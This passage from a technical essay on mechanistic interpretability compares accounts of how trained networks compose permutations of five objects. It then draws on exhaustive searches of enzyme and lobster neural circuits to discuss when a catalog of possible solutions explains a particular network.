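Every change had the same direction of effect in both groups, though noise hurt Wu and colleagues' networks more, perhaps because they were trained for less time. Stander and colleagues had considered the result for the absolute value especially telling, because the matrix account doesn't predict it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ on S₅ and from 0.071 to 0.0045 modulo 53. This drop could have a cause unrelated to cosets. ReLU(s) is half of s plus half of |s|. If the half-s terms cancel when the network adds up its units, switching to the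 absolute value roughly doubles every logit, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but a network's passing them does little to confirm it, because networks that use a different method also pass. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about interventions in this setting. A more specific test would alter only the numbers that record where the first reordering puts object 1, then check whether object 1's position in the network's answer changes as the account predicts. There is no corresponding prediction for arithmetic modulo 53.

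### An irrep that permutes points

Wu and colleagues asked which combinations of matrix entries each hidden unit uses. Their answer involves what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that every matrix of the irrep ρ permutes. The corners of the triangle form a ρ-set, because every rotation or flip moves each corner to a corner. For the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest ρ-set has five points, one for each object, spread evenly over a sphere in four-dimensional space.

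Let B be a ρ-set and let a be a fixed vector. The circuit has a hidden unit for every ordered pair of points b and b′ in B, including pairs of a point with itself. In the formulas below, a dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. The unit receives

b · ρ(x)a from the first input, and −a · ρ(y)b′ from the second,

and its output weight for the candidate z is −b · ρ(z)b′. Adding up all the units gives

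score(z | x, y) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) · ReLU[ b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ ]

The first input moves the point b, the second input moves the point b′, and the unit compares how far the two moved points lie in the direction of a. If the first point lies farther, the unit activates in proportion to the difference. It then lowers the score of any candidate z whose matrix moves b′ close to b.

If the right answer's matrix moves b′ exactly to b, the inputs have moved the two points to the same place, so their heights are equal and the unit is off. The units that would penalize the right answer most are therefore always inactive, which is not guaranteed for a wrong answer.

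Suppose the triangle's corners are at distance 1 from the center and have heights 1, 0 and −1 in the direction of a. The dot product of two different corners is −1/2. Three ordered pairs have the higher corner first, with height differences of 1, 1 and 2, so the right answer scores (1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 2. Two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. These logits resemble but do not equal the traces, which were 2, 0 and −1.

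All 36 pairs of inputs produce the same scores, though which candidate gets which score varies. This is because changing the inputs only rearranges the pairs of points, and the sum includes every pair of points. The score therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity (the reordering that changes nothing) exactly when z is the right answer. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

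Both earlier observations follow from the formula. Every weight is a combination of entries of a single irrep's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The number b · ρ(x)a depends only on where x⁻¹ moves b. The reorderings x whose inverses move b to the same point form a coset, so the unit receives the same number for all of them, as Stander and colleagues had found. If the five points of the standard irrep have heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the formula reproduces the numbers in their example.

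Wu and colleagues also proved the converse for a single set of input weights. If the weights follow one irrep and are constant on cosets, they have the form the ρ-set account requires. Neither condition is enough alone. The trace of the standard irrep follows one irrep but peaks at a single reordering, so it isn't constant on cosets. A function that equals 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but has a trivial-irrep component, so it doesn't follow one irrep.

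So for any one input to a single unit, the ρ-set account adds nothing beyond the two earlier observations combined. It does add three conditions on how the weights and units fit together. The vector a must be the same in every unit of a circuit, every pair of points must have a unit, and the output weights must match the input weights. These conditions replace the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained.

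### Which irreps a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard, although both are four-dimensional. The sizes of the ρ-sets may explain this. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five points. In the sign-standard irrep, reorderings with an odd number of swaps also send every point to the opposite side of the sphere, so the smallest ρ-set contains the five points and their five opposites. A full circuit needs one unit for each ordered pair of points, so the standard irrep needs 5² = 25 of the 128 hidden units, while the sign-standard needs 10² = 100.

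The smallest ρ-set for the six-row irrep has 20 points, so its circuit would need 400 units. This is consistent with none of the 50 networks having learned it. Wu and colleagues say the order of the set sizes matches the order of the frequencies throughout, but the match is less clear in the middle. One of the five-row irreps needs only 36 units, yet Chughtai and colleagues describe it as about as common as the sign-standard.

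Two theoretical studies from 2026 relate the choice of irreps to their dimension, the number of rows in their matrices. Marchetti and colleagues studied networks that start from very small weights and compose sequences of two or more elements. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, such networks learn one irrep at a time. If each element starts as a plain label, lower-dimensional irreps take priority. With two inputs, an irrep's priority falls with the square root of its dimension, but with five inputs it falls with the square of the dimension. In experiments on the triangle group, the delay between learning the sign irrep and the two-dimensional one grew as the sequences got longer. Marchetti and colleagues call this order a form of strong universality and think that Chughtai and colleagues could hardly have detected it with only two inputs.

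He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, found the opposite tendency. When they trained a wide network on the reorderings of four objects, more of its units settled on irreps of higher dimension. They attribute this to the random starting weights, in which higher-dimensional irreps already have a larger share. The two results are compatible because one concerns the order in which a network learns irreps and the other how many units end up with each. But neither result explains why the standard irrep is more common than the sign-standard, since both have dimension 4.

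He and colleagues also proved that, for any finite group, training almost surely leads each hidden unit to a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if the irrep's matrices contain complex numbers. The proof assumes that units square their input, that training covers every possible pair, and that logits stay small while the units converge to their irreps. The researchers tested the prediction on a group of 21 elements, some of whose irreps use complex 3 × 3 matrices, and found that each of the 20 strongest units had converged to one irrep. The result suggests that the pattern Chughtai and colleagues observed in their units is not specific to the groups they chose.

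The same theorem shows that the weights take the form a · ρ(x)b for vectors a and b. Marchetti and colleagues, whose own construction has this form, regard it as essentially equivalent to the main claim of Wu and colleagues. But the ρ-set account also requires b to belong to a small ρ-set. The standard irrep of S₅ moves a vector in a random direction to 120 different places, one for each reordering. A unit built on such a vector would receive 120 different numbers, so no cosets would be visible. The theorem therefore explains the irreps but not the cosets.

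### Guarantees from an explanation

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs. A compact proof is a guarantee of a network's accuracy that uses an explanation of its workings to avoid checking every input. The idea is that someone who really understands a network should be able to show that it works without running it on all 14,400 pairs. For the ρ-set account, the procedure is as follows:

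1. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation that assigns each hidden unit an irrep, a ρ-set and the vectors in the formula. It builds an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Because of bi-equivariance, the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so running the idealized network once is enough.
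3. From the differences between the actual and the idealized weights, it calculates for each pair how much of that lead the actual network could lose.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible loss. On those pairs, the actual network must give the right answer.

The program's guarantee remains true even if the explanation is wrong, but it is weaker because a wrong explanation produces an idealized network that is far from the actual one.

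Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random starts. Running each network on every pair showed perfect accuracy and took 2.20 seconds on average. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent, while the coset proofs guaranteed 0 percent for every network.

Few networks were near the average guarantee of 50.4 percent. About half had guarantees close to 100 percent, and most of the others had guarantees of zero. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found two ways in which networks departed from the account. In some, the vector a varied from unit to unit. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no unit. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as Yip and colleagues found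 for modular addition.

The 55 networks with neither departure had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent. Since 55 percent of 91.7 is 50.4, the other 45 networks added almost nothing to the overall average. The researchers chose what to exclude after seeing which proofs failed, so the 91.7 percent figure benefits from hindsight. But the criteria concern the weights, not the guarantee, and the result is still strong evidence for the account. The proof requires the network's weights to be close to the predicted ones, which is much stricter than requiring the predicted weights to give the same answers.

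The 0.75 seconds don't include the time spent finding the explanation, so they overstate the savings. For each network, the researchers ran an automated search several times and kept the explanation that gave the best guarantee. The advantage should still grow for larger groups. If the number of hidden units is fixed, the time to check every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time for the compact proof grows with the square.

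A guarantee of 0 percent doesn't show that the coset account is false. The account leaves open exactly which numbers a unit assigns to its cosets and how large its output weights are, so the program had to use the worst case for both. The idealized coset networks gave the right answers, but their margins were too small to make up for the possible differences from the actual networks. Wu and colleagues add that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. They regard a guarantee close to the true accuracy as strong evidence for an account, and a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. By contrast, failed interventions would have been strong evidence against the coset account, while successful ones were only weak evidence for it.

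The ρ-set account did slightly worse on S₄, the group of reorderings of four objects, than on S₅, and much worse on A₅, the group of 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The share of networks that departed from the account in one of the two ways was 45 percent for S₅, 48 percent for S₄ and 78 percent for A₅. Missing pairs were much more common in S₄ and A₅ than in S₅. Wu and colleagues connect this with ρ-sets that are large relative to the group, since the number of units a full circuit needs is the square of the number of points. Doubling the hidden layer to 256 units for A₅ made no significant difference.

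All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those for which the proofs failed, had units that followed a single irrep and were nearly constant on cosets. These two older observations therefore hold more widely than the ρ-set account, which combines them. For the 45 S₅ networks that depart from that account, researchers know what the individual units respond to but have not fully explained how the units together produce the right answer.

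## What a list explains before it is matched to any network

Someone who has a list of ways to do a task, but doesn't know which one a given network uses, can't yet explain how that network does it. They may still be able to use the list to answer other questions: whether every network must do the task the same way, how a network with that architecture can do it at all, what the solutions have in common, and why one solution appears rather than another. How reliable the answers are depends on how researchers made the list.

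### Collected and exhaustive lists

The catalogs for modular addition and group composition list the solutions that researchers happened to find in the networks they trained or devised on paper. Such a list is good evidence that something is possible, because one example is enough, but it is weaker evidence about solutions in general. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, analyzed only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. If someone had noted in 2023 that both named algorithms use circles, that pattern would have been partly a result of this selection.

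To make an exhaustive list, researchers define a space of candidates, test them all and record which ones work. Such a list can support the claim that no other solution exists within that space, but only as far as the test is reliable. Biologists have made such lists for small circuits of enzymes and of nerve cells.

### Enzyme circuits that adapt

Many biological sensors respond to a change in their input and then return to their earlier output, even though the new input continues. This adaptation lets a cell detect further changes against any background level. In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) asked which three-enzyme circuits can adapt.

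In Ma and colleagues' model, enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can regulate the other two. Each enzyme can activate, deactivate or have no effect on each of the three, including itself. This makes nine possible links with three options each, or 3⁹ = 19,683 circuits. In 3,645 of them the input can't reach the output, so the researchers tested the other 16,038.

The behavior of a circuit also depends on how strongly and how quickly each enzyme acts, so Ma and colleagues simulated every circuit with 10,000 different sets of constants. In most simulations they raised the input by 20 percent. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20 percent and then settled within 2 percent of its old level. Only about 0.01 percent of the 160 million combinations of circuit and constants passed. They called a circuit robust if it passed with more than 10 sets of constants,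 and 395 circuits did.

All 395 belong to one of two families. In 166 of them, B acts as a buffer in a feedback loop. In a simple case, B changes at the rate

dB/dt = k · (C − C*)

where C* is a fixed level that doesn't depend on the input. When the output rises above C*, B builds up and pushes it down, and B stops changing only when C is back at C*. The other 229 circuits use feedforward. In a simple case, A activates both C and B, while B deactivates C. If B settles at a level proportional to A, a stronger input increases both effects on C by the same factor, and the final output stays the same. C responds briefly because B takes time to catch up.

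Ma and colleagues also derived mathematically why there are two families. Let the effect of one enzyme on another be how much a small increase in the first changes the rate of the second. For small changes in the input, perfect adaptation requires

(effect of A on B) × (effect of B on C) = (effect of B on itself) × (effect of A on C)

Unless the constants happen to have the right values, this can hold in two ways. Both sides can be zero, which gives the feedback family, or they can be equal but nonzero, which gives the feedforward family.

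According to a well-known model, the bacterium *E. coli* uses the feedback method to adapt as it swims toward food. Studying this one case more closely wouldn't reveal that a second method exists, or that three-enzyme circuits have no third. It might also suggest that any negative feedback loop is enough, but fewer than 400 of the 11,070 circuits with such a loop were robust. Most of the 11,070 lacked the buffer.

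The result covers only the kind of circuit that Ma and colleagues searched. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* reports the same two families in gene circuits, but there the buffer in the feedback family must also activate itself, which is optional in enzyme circuits. The broad division into two types seems to hold more widely. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* describes a theorem that applies to many biological systems and implies that any circuit that adapts must contain a negative feedback loop or a feedforward loop with opposing effects.

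### Twenty million versions of a lobster's rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modeled the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of nerve cells in the nervous system of a lobster's stomach fire in turn. Their model has three cells, one for each group, and seven synapses between them. They kept this wiring the same and varied the model's parameters.

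The simulations covered all 20,250,000 combinations of five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of the second cell, six of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse. The strengths ranged from zero to a level at which the synapse largely controls the receiving cell. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 percent, the cells fired in the right order. Of these, 452,516 also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst.

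The matching circuits were very different inside. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the weakest to the strongest. Prinz and colleagues then picked out groups of a few hundred circuits that were within 10 percent of a chosen circuit on all 15 measures. Within these groups, most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

The exception was the synapse from the second cell to the third. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the matching circuits, although the tests went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. Measurements from one lobster would give the strength of every synapse, but they wouldn't show that the rhythm depends on this one being weak, or that it tolerates large changes in any of the others if the rest of the circuit compensates.

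The simulations show which settings would work, but not which ones lobsters have. *Models Wagging the Dog* critically examines the further conclusion that real circuits are built with such different settings, and discusses whether databases of models are suited to this kind of question. The circuits also vary only in a limited way. They all share one wiring diagram, so they differ more like two networks that add with different frequencies than like one that uses a disc and one that uses a torus.

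### Refuting claims of necessity

A single counterexample refutes the claim that every system must do a task in one particular way, so a list of alternatives can refute it without being complete. Prinz and colleagues found many counterexamples to the common assumption that a neural circuit works only if the properties of its cells and synapses have specific values.

It can be harder to tell whether something is a counterexample. Green and Jones (2016), in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, report that the engineer John Doyle's group concluded in 2000 that robust perfect adaptation requires integral feedback, which means correcting the output using a running total of its past errors. The buffer in the feedback family keeps such a total. The feedforward family looks like a counterexample because it needs no link from the output back to the other enzymes.

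A simplified feedforward circuit shows why this is less clear. Suppose B rises at the rate A − B, and C at the rate A − B − C, so that C always returns to 0. Then B − C rises at the rate

(A − B) − (A − B − C) = C

The difference B − C is therefore a running total of the output's error, though no single enzyme stores it. The rate of C can also be written as A − (B − C) − 2C, so this total pushes the output back. The circuit's integral feedback is visible in the equations but not in the links between enzymes. As with the clock and the pizza, whether there are two methods depends on the level of description.

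For neural networks, it also matters whether a claim of necessity is about what a network can do or what training produces. The lookup table that Morwani and colleagues constructed refutes the claim that a network of squaring units can add only by using waves, but only a trained network could refute the claim that training always leads to waves. The disc and the torus are a better counterexample than the clock and the pizza to the claim that all trained networks combine their inputs in the same way, because researchers found both the disc and the torus in trained networks, while the clock's status is disputed.

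### Showing how an architecture can do the task

The simplest version of the pizza algorithm shows how a network with constant attention could add modulo 59. Someone might doubt this is possible because such attention can't multiply, but the algorithm uses absolute values instead. It answers the doubt even if no trained network doubles the angle in exactly that way. As with Dray's ladder, this explains little to someone who never had the doubt.

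One example can show that an architecture is sufficient, but showing that it is insufficient takes an exhaustive search or a proof. Ma and colleagues tested all 81 circuits made of only A and C, and none adapted with any of the constants they tried. Neither did any three-enzyme circuit with only two links. These failures help explain what the third enzyme and the third link are for. But they had to sample the constants, so the search alone could have missed a circuit that works only for a rare combination.

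### Finding what the solutions share

The task is more likely to require a feature that appears in every solution than one that appears in only one. This is why neuroscientists sometimes build many models. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 models of the lobster rhythm that have different settings but similar outputs, built to check that the results didn't depend on one set of starting values.

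In all the listed solutions to group composition, each unit follows a single irrep and is nearly constant on cosets. An unexamined network with the same architecture and task is more likely to have these features than to use any particular irrep.

Any feature shared by every entry in a collected list may be missing from the next one. The clock and the pizza both rely on several circles to separate the answers, but Tan and colleagues described networks that add modulo 97 with only one circle. A small collection may also fail to show how the features depend on one another. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports using simulated evolution to produce circuits with the lobster rhythm. Seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of their allowed range, but the researchers considered their sample too small to analyze how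 the parameters vary together.

### Why this solution rather than that one

It is hard to explain why a network adds with waves without naming an alternative. If the alternative is a lookup table, the answer is that waves give a larger margin for the same total size of weights. For S₅, comparing the standard irrep with the sign-standard irrep led to an explanation based on how many hidden units each one needs. A correct account of a single network that uses the standard irrep wouldn't have raised the question of why it used that irrep rather than the other.

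The enzyme study shows that knowing the alternatives is not enough to explain why one is found and another isn't. Feedforward circuits adapted more reliably than feedback circuits in the simulations, but in 2009 Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case in nature. They suggested this might be because enzymes often act cooperatively, so their effect rises more steeply than in the basic model. This helps B work as a buffer but makes it harder for B to stay proportional to A. They also allowed that biologists might not have looked at enough systems. The list showed that feedforward circuits were a possible alternative, but explaining their apparent absence required chemistry or further observation. For neural networks, the explanation usually has to come from the training process.

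The network also has to be big enough to hold the alternative. The lookup table was too big for the networks that Morwani and colleagues trained, so the margin explains the preference for waves over the table only in networks wide enough to hold both.

### Whether a list explains or only guides the search

Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, argues that this kind of work is a stage in the search for an explanation. Like Craver, Matthiessen holds that an explanation describes the mechanism at work in a particular system. Showing that robust adaptation requires integral feedback reduces the number of how-possibly mechanisms, but someone must still find out which molecules carry out the feedback and how.

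Matthiessen points out that a thermostat can also use integral feedback. If the principle alone explained the bacterium's behavior, it would explain the thermostat's too, and biologists would have no way to tell the two apart. Matthiessen also finds the principle circular as an explanation of why the bacterium has integral feedback. The bacterium is said to have it because it adapts perfectly, and its perfect adaptation is also the evidence that it needs it. The principle also doesn't explain differences between species, such as why *Bacillus subtilis* has three adaptation systems and *E. coli* has one.

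Green and Jones agree that lists guide research. In one of their examples, researchers studying fruit fly embryos simulated more than 66,000 versions of a protein network and found 198 that kept working when the amounts of the components were halved. A feature common to all 198 suggested a mechanism, which later experiments confirmed. But Green and Jones hold that facts about a space of possibilities can also be explanatory in their own right, because people ask more than one kind of question. An explanation of how *E. coli* adapts has to describe its proteins, while an explanation of why systems with different proteins all adapt has to leave those differences out.

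I think this answers the thermostat objection, since someone asking what two systems have in common wants a shared explanation. It doesn't fully answer the charge of circularity, because the need for a structure doesn't explain how an organism came to have it. The enumeration explains a more limited fact, that if no circuit of two enzymes can adapt, neither evolution nor an engineer will get one to do so. *Design Principles and Mechanistic Explanation* is closer to Matthiessen's side. It argues that design principles, such as the layered network known as the multilayer perceptron, help with mechanistic explanation and don't provide a separate, non-mechanistic kind. Its reasons are that all mechanisms are general to some degree and that many design principles are themselves causal systems.

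### Questions about one network and about many

The objection is right about questions that concern one neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's at each layer, so matching the network's output is not enough. They also require an explanation to refer to real entities inside the network. By these standards, a catalog entry doesn't explain an unexamined network, however well it explains another network with the same score.

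Questions about many networks are different. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by the same authors, asks what makes one explanation better than another, a question prompted partly by the rival accounts of group composition. It lists several virtues, including unification and the use of general laws or universal principles about neural networks, and finds that current methods often neglect both. It measures unification by how much better an explanation predicts a set of observations together than one at a time.

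Work on catalogs can supply such principles. McCracken and colleagues' result that the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus explains why a few circles are enough in networks with different seeds and frequencies. A faithful account of one network with five circles would show that five were enough there, but not why the number stays small as the modulus grows. The result applies to an unexamined network only if that network uses circles in the same way, which someone would still have to check.

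Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend a similar pluralism, in which the best description of a network depends on the aim, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalizes. They also recommend testing for behavior characteristic of a particular algorithm, such as errors in unusual cases. A catalog makes this easier, because each entry implies where a network using that algorithm would have trouble. A network using the pizza algorithm should show a smaller lead for the right answer when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, and anyone who can see the logits can check for this before examining the weights. Finding the pattern would favor the pizza algorithm, but its absence wouldn't rule the algorithm out, because weaker waves like those Yip and colleagues found can hide the pattern.

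## When a listed solution may be taken to explain a particular network

Suppose a researcher has a trained network that adds modulo 59 and a list of three ways it could do so: the disc, the torus and the lookup table. Tests rule out the torus and the table, so the researcher concludes that the network uses the disc. This is inference by elimination, the most direct way to get from a catalog to a claim about one network. The conclusion depends on four assumptions: that the list contains the right answer, that the tests can distinguish the entries, that the network doesn't combine several of them, and that the disc account covers the inputs that matter.

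### What elimination requires

The list for modular addition has been incomplete before. In 2024, a researcher who ruled out the pizza for a network with joined inputs would have settled on the clock, because nobody had described the torus yet. It is safer to include "something else" in the list and give it its own probability. That probability would have been 45 percent for the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅, even after three teams had studied the task.

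A test supports one entry over another only if the two entries predict different results. The interventions on the S₅ networks were weak tests in this sense, because networks that can't use cosets also passed them. A test can also be too lenient. Researchers often test a circuit, a selected set of connections inside a network, by disabling everything else and measuring how well the circuit does the task alone. But many studies keep every connection that starts from a selected component, including unselected ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two procedures on a core of connections that recurred in all its conditions. The core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient procedure, depending on the model.

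Elimination also goes wrong if the network uses two entries at once. Even the S₅ networks that fit the ρ-set account, in which each hidden unit compares two points that an irrep permutes, can contain a second method. For the sign irrep, Wu and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only two hidden units and a constant for each answer:

score(z | x, y) = s(z) − s(z) · ReLU[s(x) − s(y)] − s(z) · ReLU[s(y) − s(x)]

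Here s is the sign irrep, which is 1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones. If x and y have the same sign, both ReLU terms are zero and the score is s(z), which favors even reorderings. If the signs differ, one ReLU term is 2 and the score is −s(z), which favors odd ones. A network can use this shortcut alongside a full circuit for the standard irrep, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

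A network may also switch methods from one input to the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained ten small transformers to do this. Each prompt began with one of two cues. One cue required the network to find where a given symbol had appeared earlier in the prompt and copy the symbol after it. The other required it to answer from a memorized table, using only the given symbol. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired the copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the hidden units in those layers did the reverse. An explanation based only on prompts with the copying cue could therefore be correct for those prompts and wrong for the others.

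A claim about how a network works therefore has to specify which inputs it covers. On S₅, a researcher can run all 14,400 pairs, but an explanation may account for fewer pairs than the network gets right. A compact proof that guarantees 95 percent accuracy leaves up to 720 pairs unaccounted for. Nobody can run a language model on every possible sentence, so the choice of test inputs matters even more there.

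### One more network on S₅

Suppose someone trains another S₅ network exactly as Wu and colleagues trained their 100, but with a new seed. Since 55 of the 100 fit the ρ-set account, the probability that the new one fits is about 55 percent before anyone looks inside, give or take 10 percentage points because the sample is small. A test result then changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of fitting networks with this result) / (share of other networks with this result)

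The odds before the test are 55 to 45. Suppose the researcher finds that every hidden unit follows a single irrep and is nearly constant on cosets. The probability stays at 55 percent even though the ρ-set account predicts both features, because all 100 networks had them and the fraction is therefore 1. A perfect score on every pair doesn't change the probability either.

A tight accuracy proof greatly strengthens the case that a listed solution explains a particular network. For 45 of the 100 networks, the proof based on the ρ-set account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. These 45 must have fit the account, because the guarantees for networks that didn't fit it were close to zero.

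None of the 45 non-fitting networks had a tight proof, so the true share of such networks that would get one is probably below 6.5 percent. If the share were 6.5 percent, a tight proof would raise the odds to about 15 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. The true probability should be higher, because a tight proof requires the weights to match the account closely.

Failing to get a tight proof is less conclusive. The account fits 10 of the 55 networks without one, so the probability that it fits such a network falls to 18 percent. An unusually high loss is a weaker sign against the account. High losses were more common in networks whose vector a varied from unit to unit, but the vectors in those networks still all lay in a single plane, which suggests that the account may need only a limited change to cover them.

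The 55 percent applies to one group, one architecture and one training procedure. Only 22 percent of the networks trained on A₅ fit, so someone who assumed 55 percent there would start with odds more than four times too high. A different weight decay, learning rate or number of units could also change the share, and only training more networks would show by how much. In the experiments on modular addition, changing only the attention rate replaced most pizza-like networks with clock-like ones. For a network of unknown origin, there is no share to start from. The accuracy proof is much less sensitive to these changes because it is a calculation on the particular network's weights.

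### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The calculation assumes that a network that fits one account doesn't fit a rival equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

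Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and to output 1 if either holds. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas with up to three levels of gates.

They distinguish two strategies for explaining a network:

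- **Where-then-what** starts with the network. Researchers look for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what each of its units computes.
- **What-then-where** starts with an algorithm. Researchers look for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values, then use interchange interventions to test whether those places play the right roles.

With the where-then-what strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then labeled the units in each circuit with logic gates that matched the units' activity. On average, 535.8 complete sets of labels worked for each circuit, for a total of 45,543. With the what-then-where strategy, they tested only two algorithms. Both passed every interchange intervention, and the two had 159 possible placements in the network in total.

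A made-up example shows how one unit can have two valid labels. Suppose a hidden unit adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "at least one input is 1" if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and "both inputs are 1" if only 2 does. Now suppose a second unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and a third only when neither is. These two units already determine the answer, so either label for the first unit is consistent with the network's output.

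The totals overstate the problem for catalogs, because Méloux and colleagues also count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A catalog entry describes an algorithm and doesn't say which units must carry it out. But the different labels for a single circuit describe different algorithms, and so do the two explanations that passed the interventions, so passing the usual tests was not enough to identify the catalog entry for this network.

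The problem was worse in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, even though the search skipped the densest circuits, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement.

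Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that a more demanding task allows fewer alternatives. Composition in S₅ is much more demanding than XOR, but its networks are also much larger, too large to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone.

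### Accepting several explanations or tightening the tests

Méloux and colleagues discuss the option of accepting several explanations of a network, as long as each one helps people predict and control it. Their example is a dispute over an intervention method. Critics said the method could activate pathways that are normally dormant, and other researchers replied that the resulting explanations still predicted the network's behavior and could be used to change it. This is a good reply for someone who wants to control the network, but it doesn't establish which catalog entry the network uses.

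The alternative is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in the experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend combining several kinds of tests. Compact proofs partly meet the stricter requirement, because any difference between the actual weights and the predicted ones can weaken the guarantee.

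A unique explanation may not be achievable at all. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Some explanations of networks may be equivalent in the same way, in which case testing their predictions won't decide between them.

### Maps that do the network's work

The intermediate values of an algorithm are often spread over many hidden units. To test for such a value, researchers use a map that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They copy the coordinates assigned to the value from one run into another, convert the result back into ordinary activity, and let the network finish its calculation. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

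They proved that, under five assumptions, some map will perfectly align the network with any algorithm for the task. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has possible states that lead to each output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
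5. The network does the task correctly.

This depends on the second assumption. If every input leaves the network in a different state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After the swap, it can produce a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the intervention succeeds because of the map's computation rather than the network's.

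A flexible map could make a network that uses the disc look like one that uses the clock. With addition modulo 59, every midpoint has a direction, and the map could double the angle of that direction to get the angle for a + b before the network has computed it. A rotation can't double angles, so a researcher who used only rotations would be less likely to make this mistake.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the interchange interventions reached 100 percent accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy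 rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, although it was sometimes higher.

The choice of map also affected where the researchers found a value. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared. A claim that a network computes something in a particular layer can therefore depend on the map as much as on the network.

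The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment with the sentences about giving, Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from the map's training data, and its accuracy was low. They conclude that such tests should include generalization, but they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be. Linear maps avoid trivial matches but can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

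Researchers matching a catalog entry to a network can reduce the risk of a false match by choosing the type of map between the two in advance, testing the map on new inputs, and repeating the procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network matches the entry just as well, the match isn't evidence that training produced the listed algorithm.

### Whether different circuits compute different things

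If two searches of the same model find different circuits, the model may have two methods, or each search may have found part of a single method. Two studies from 2026 support different interpretations.

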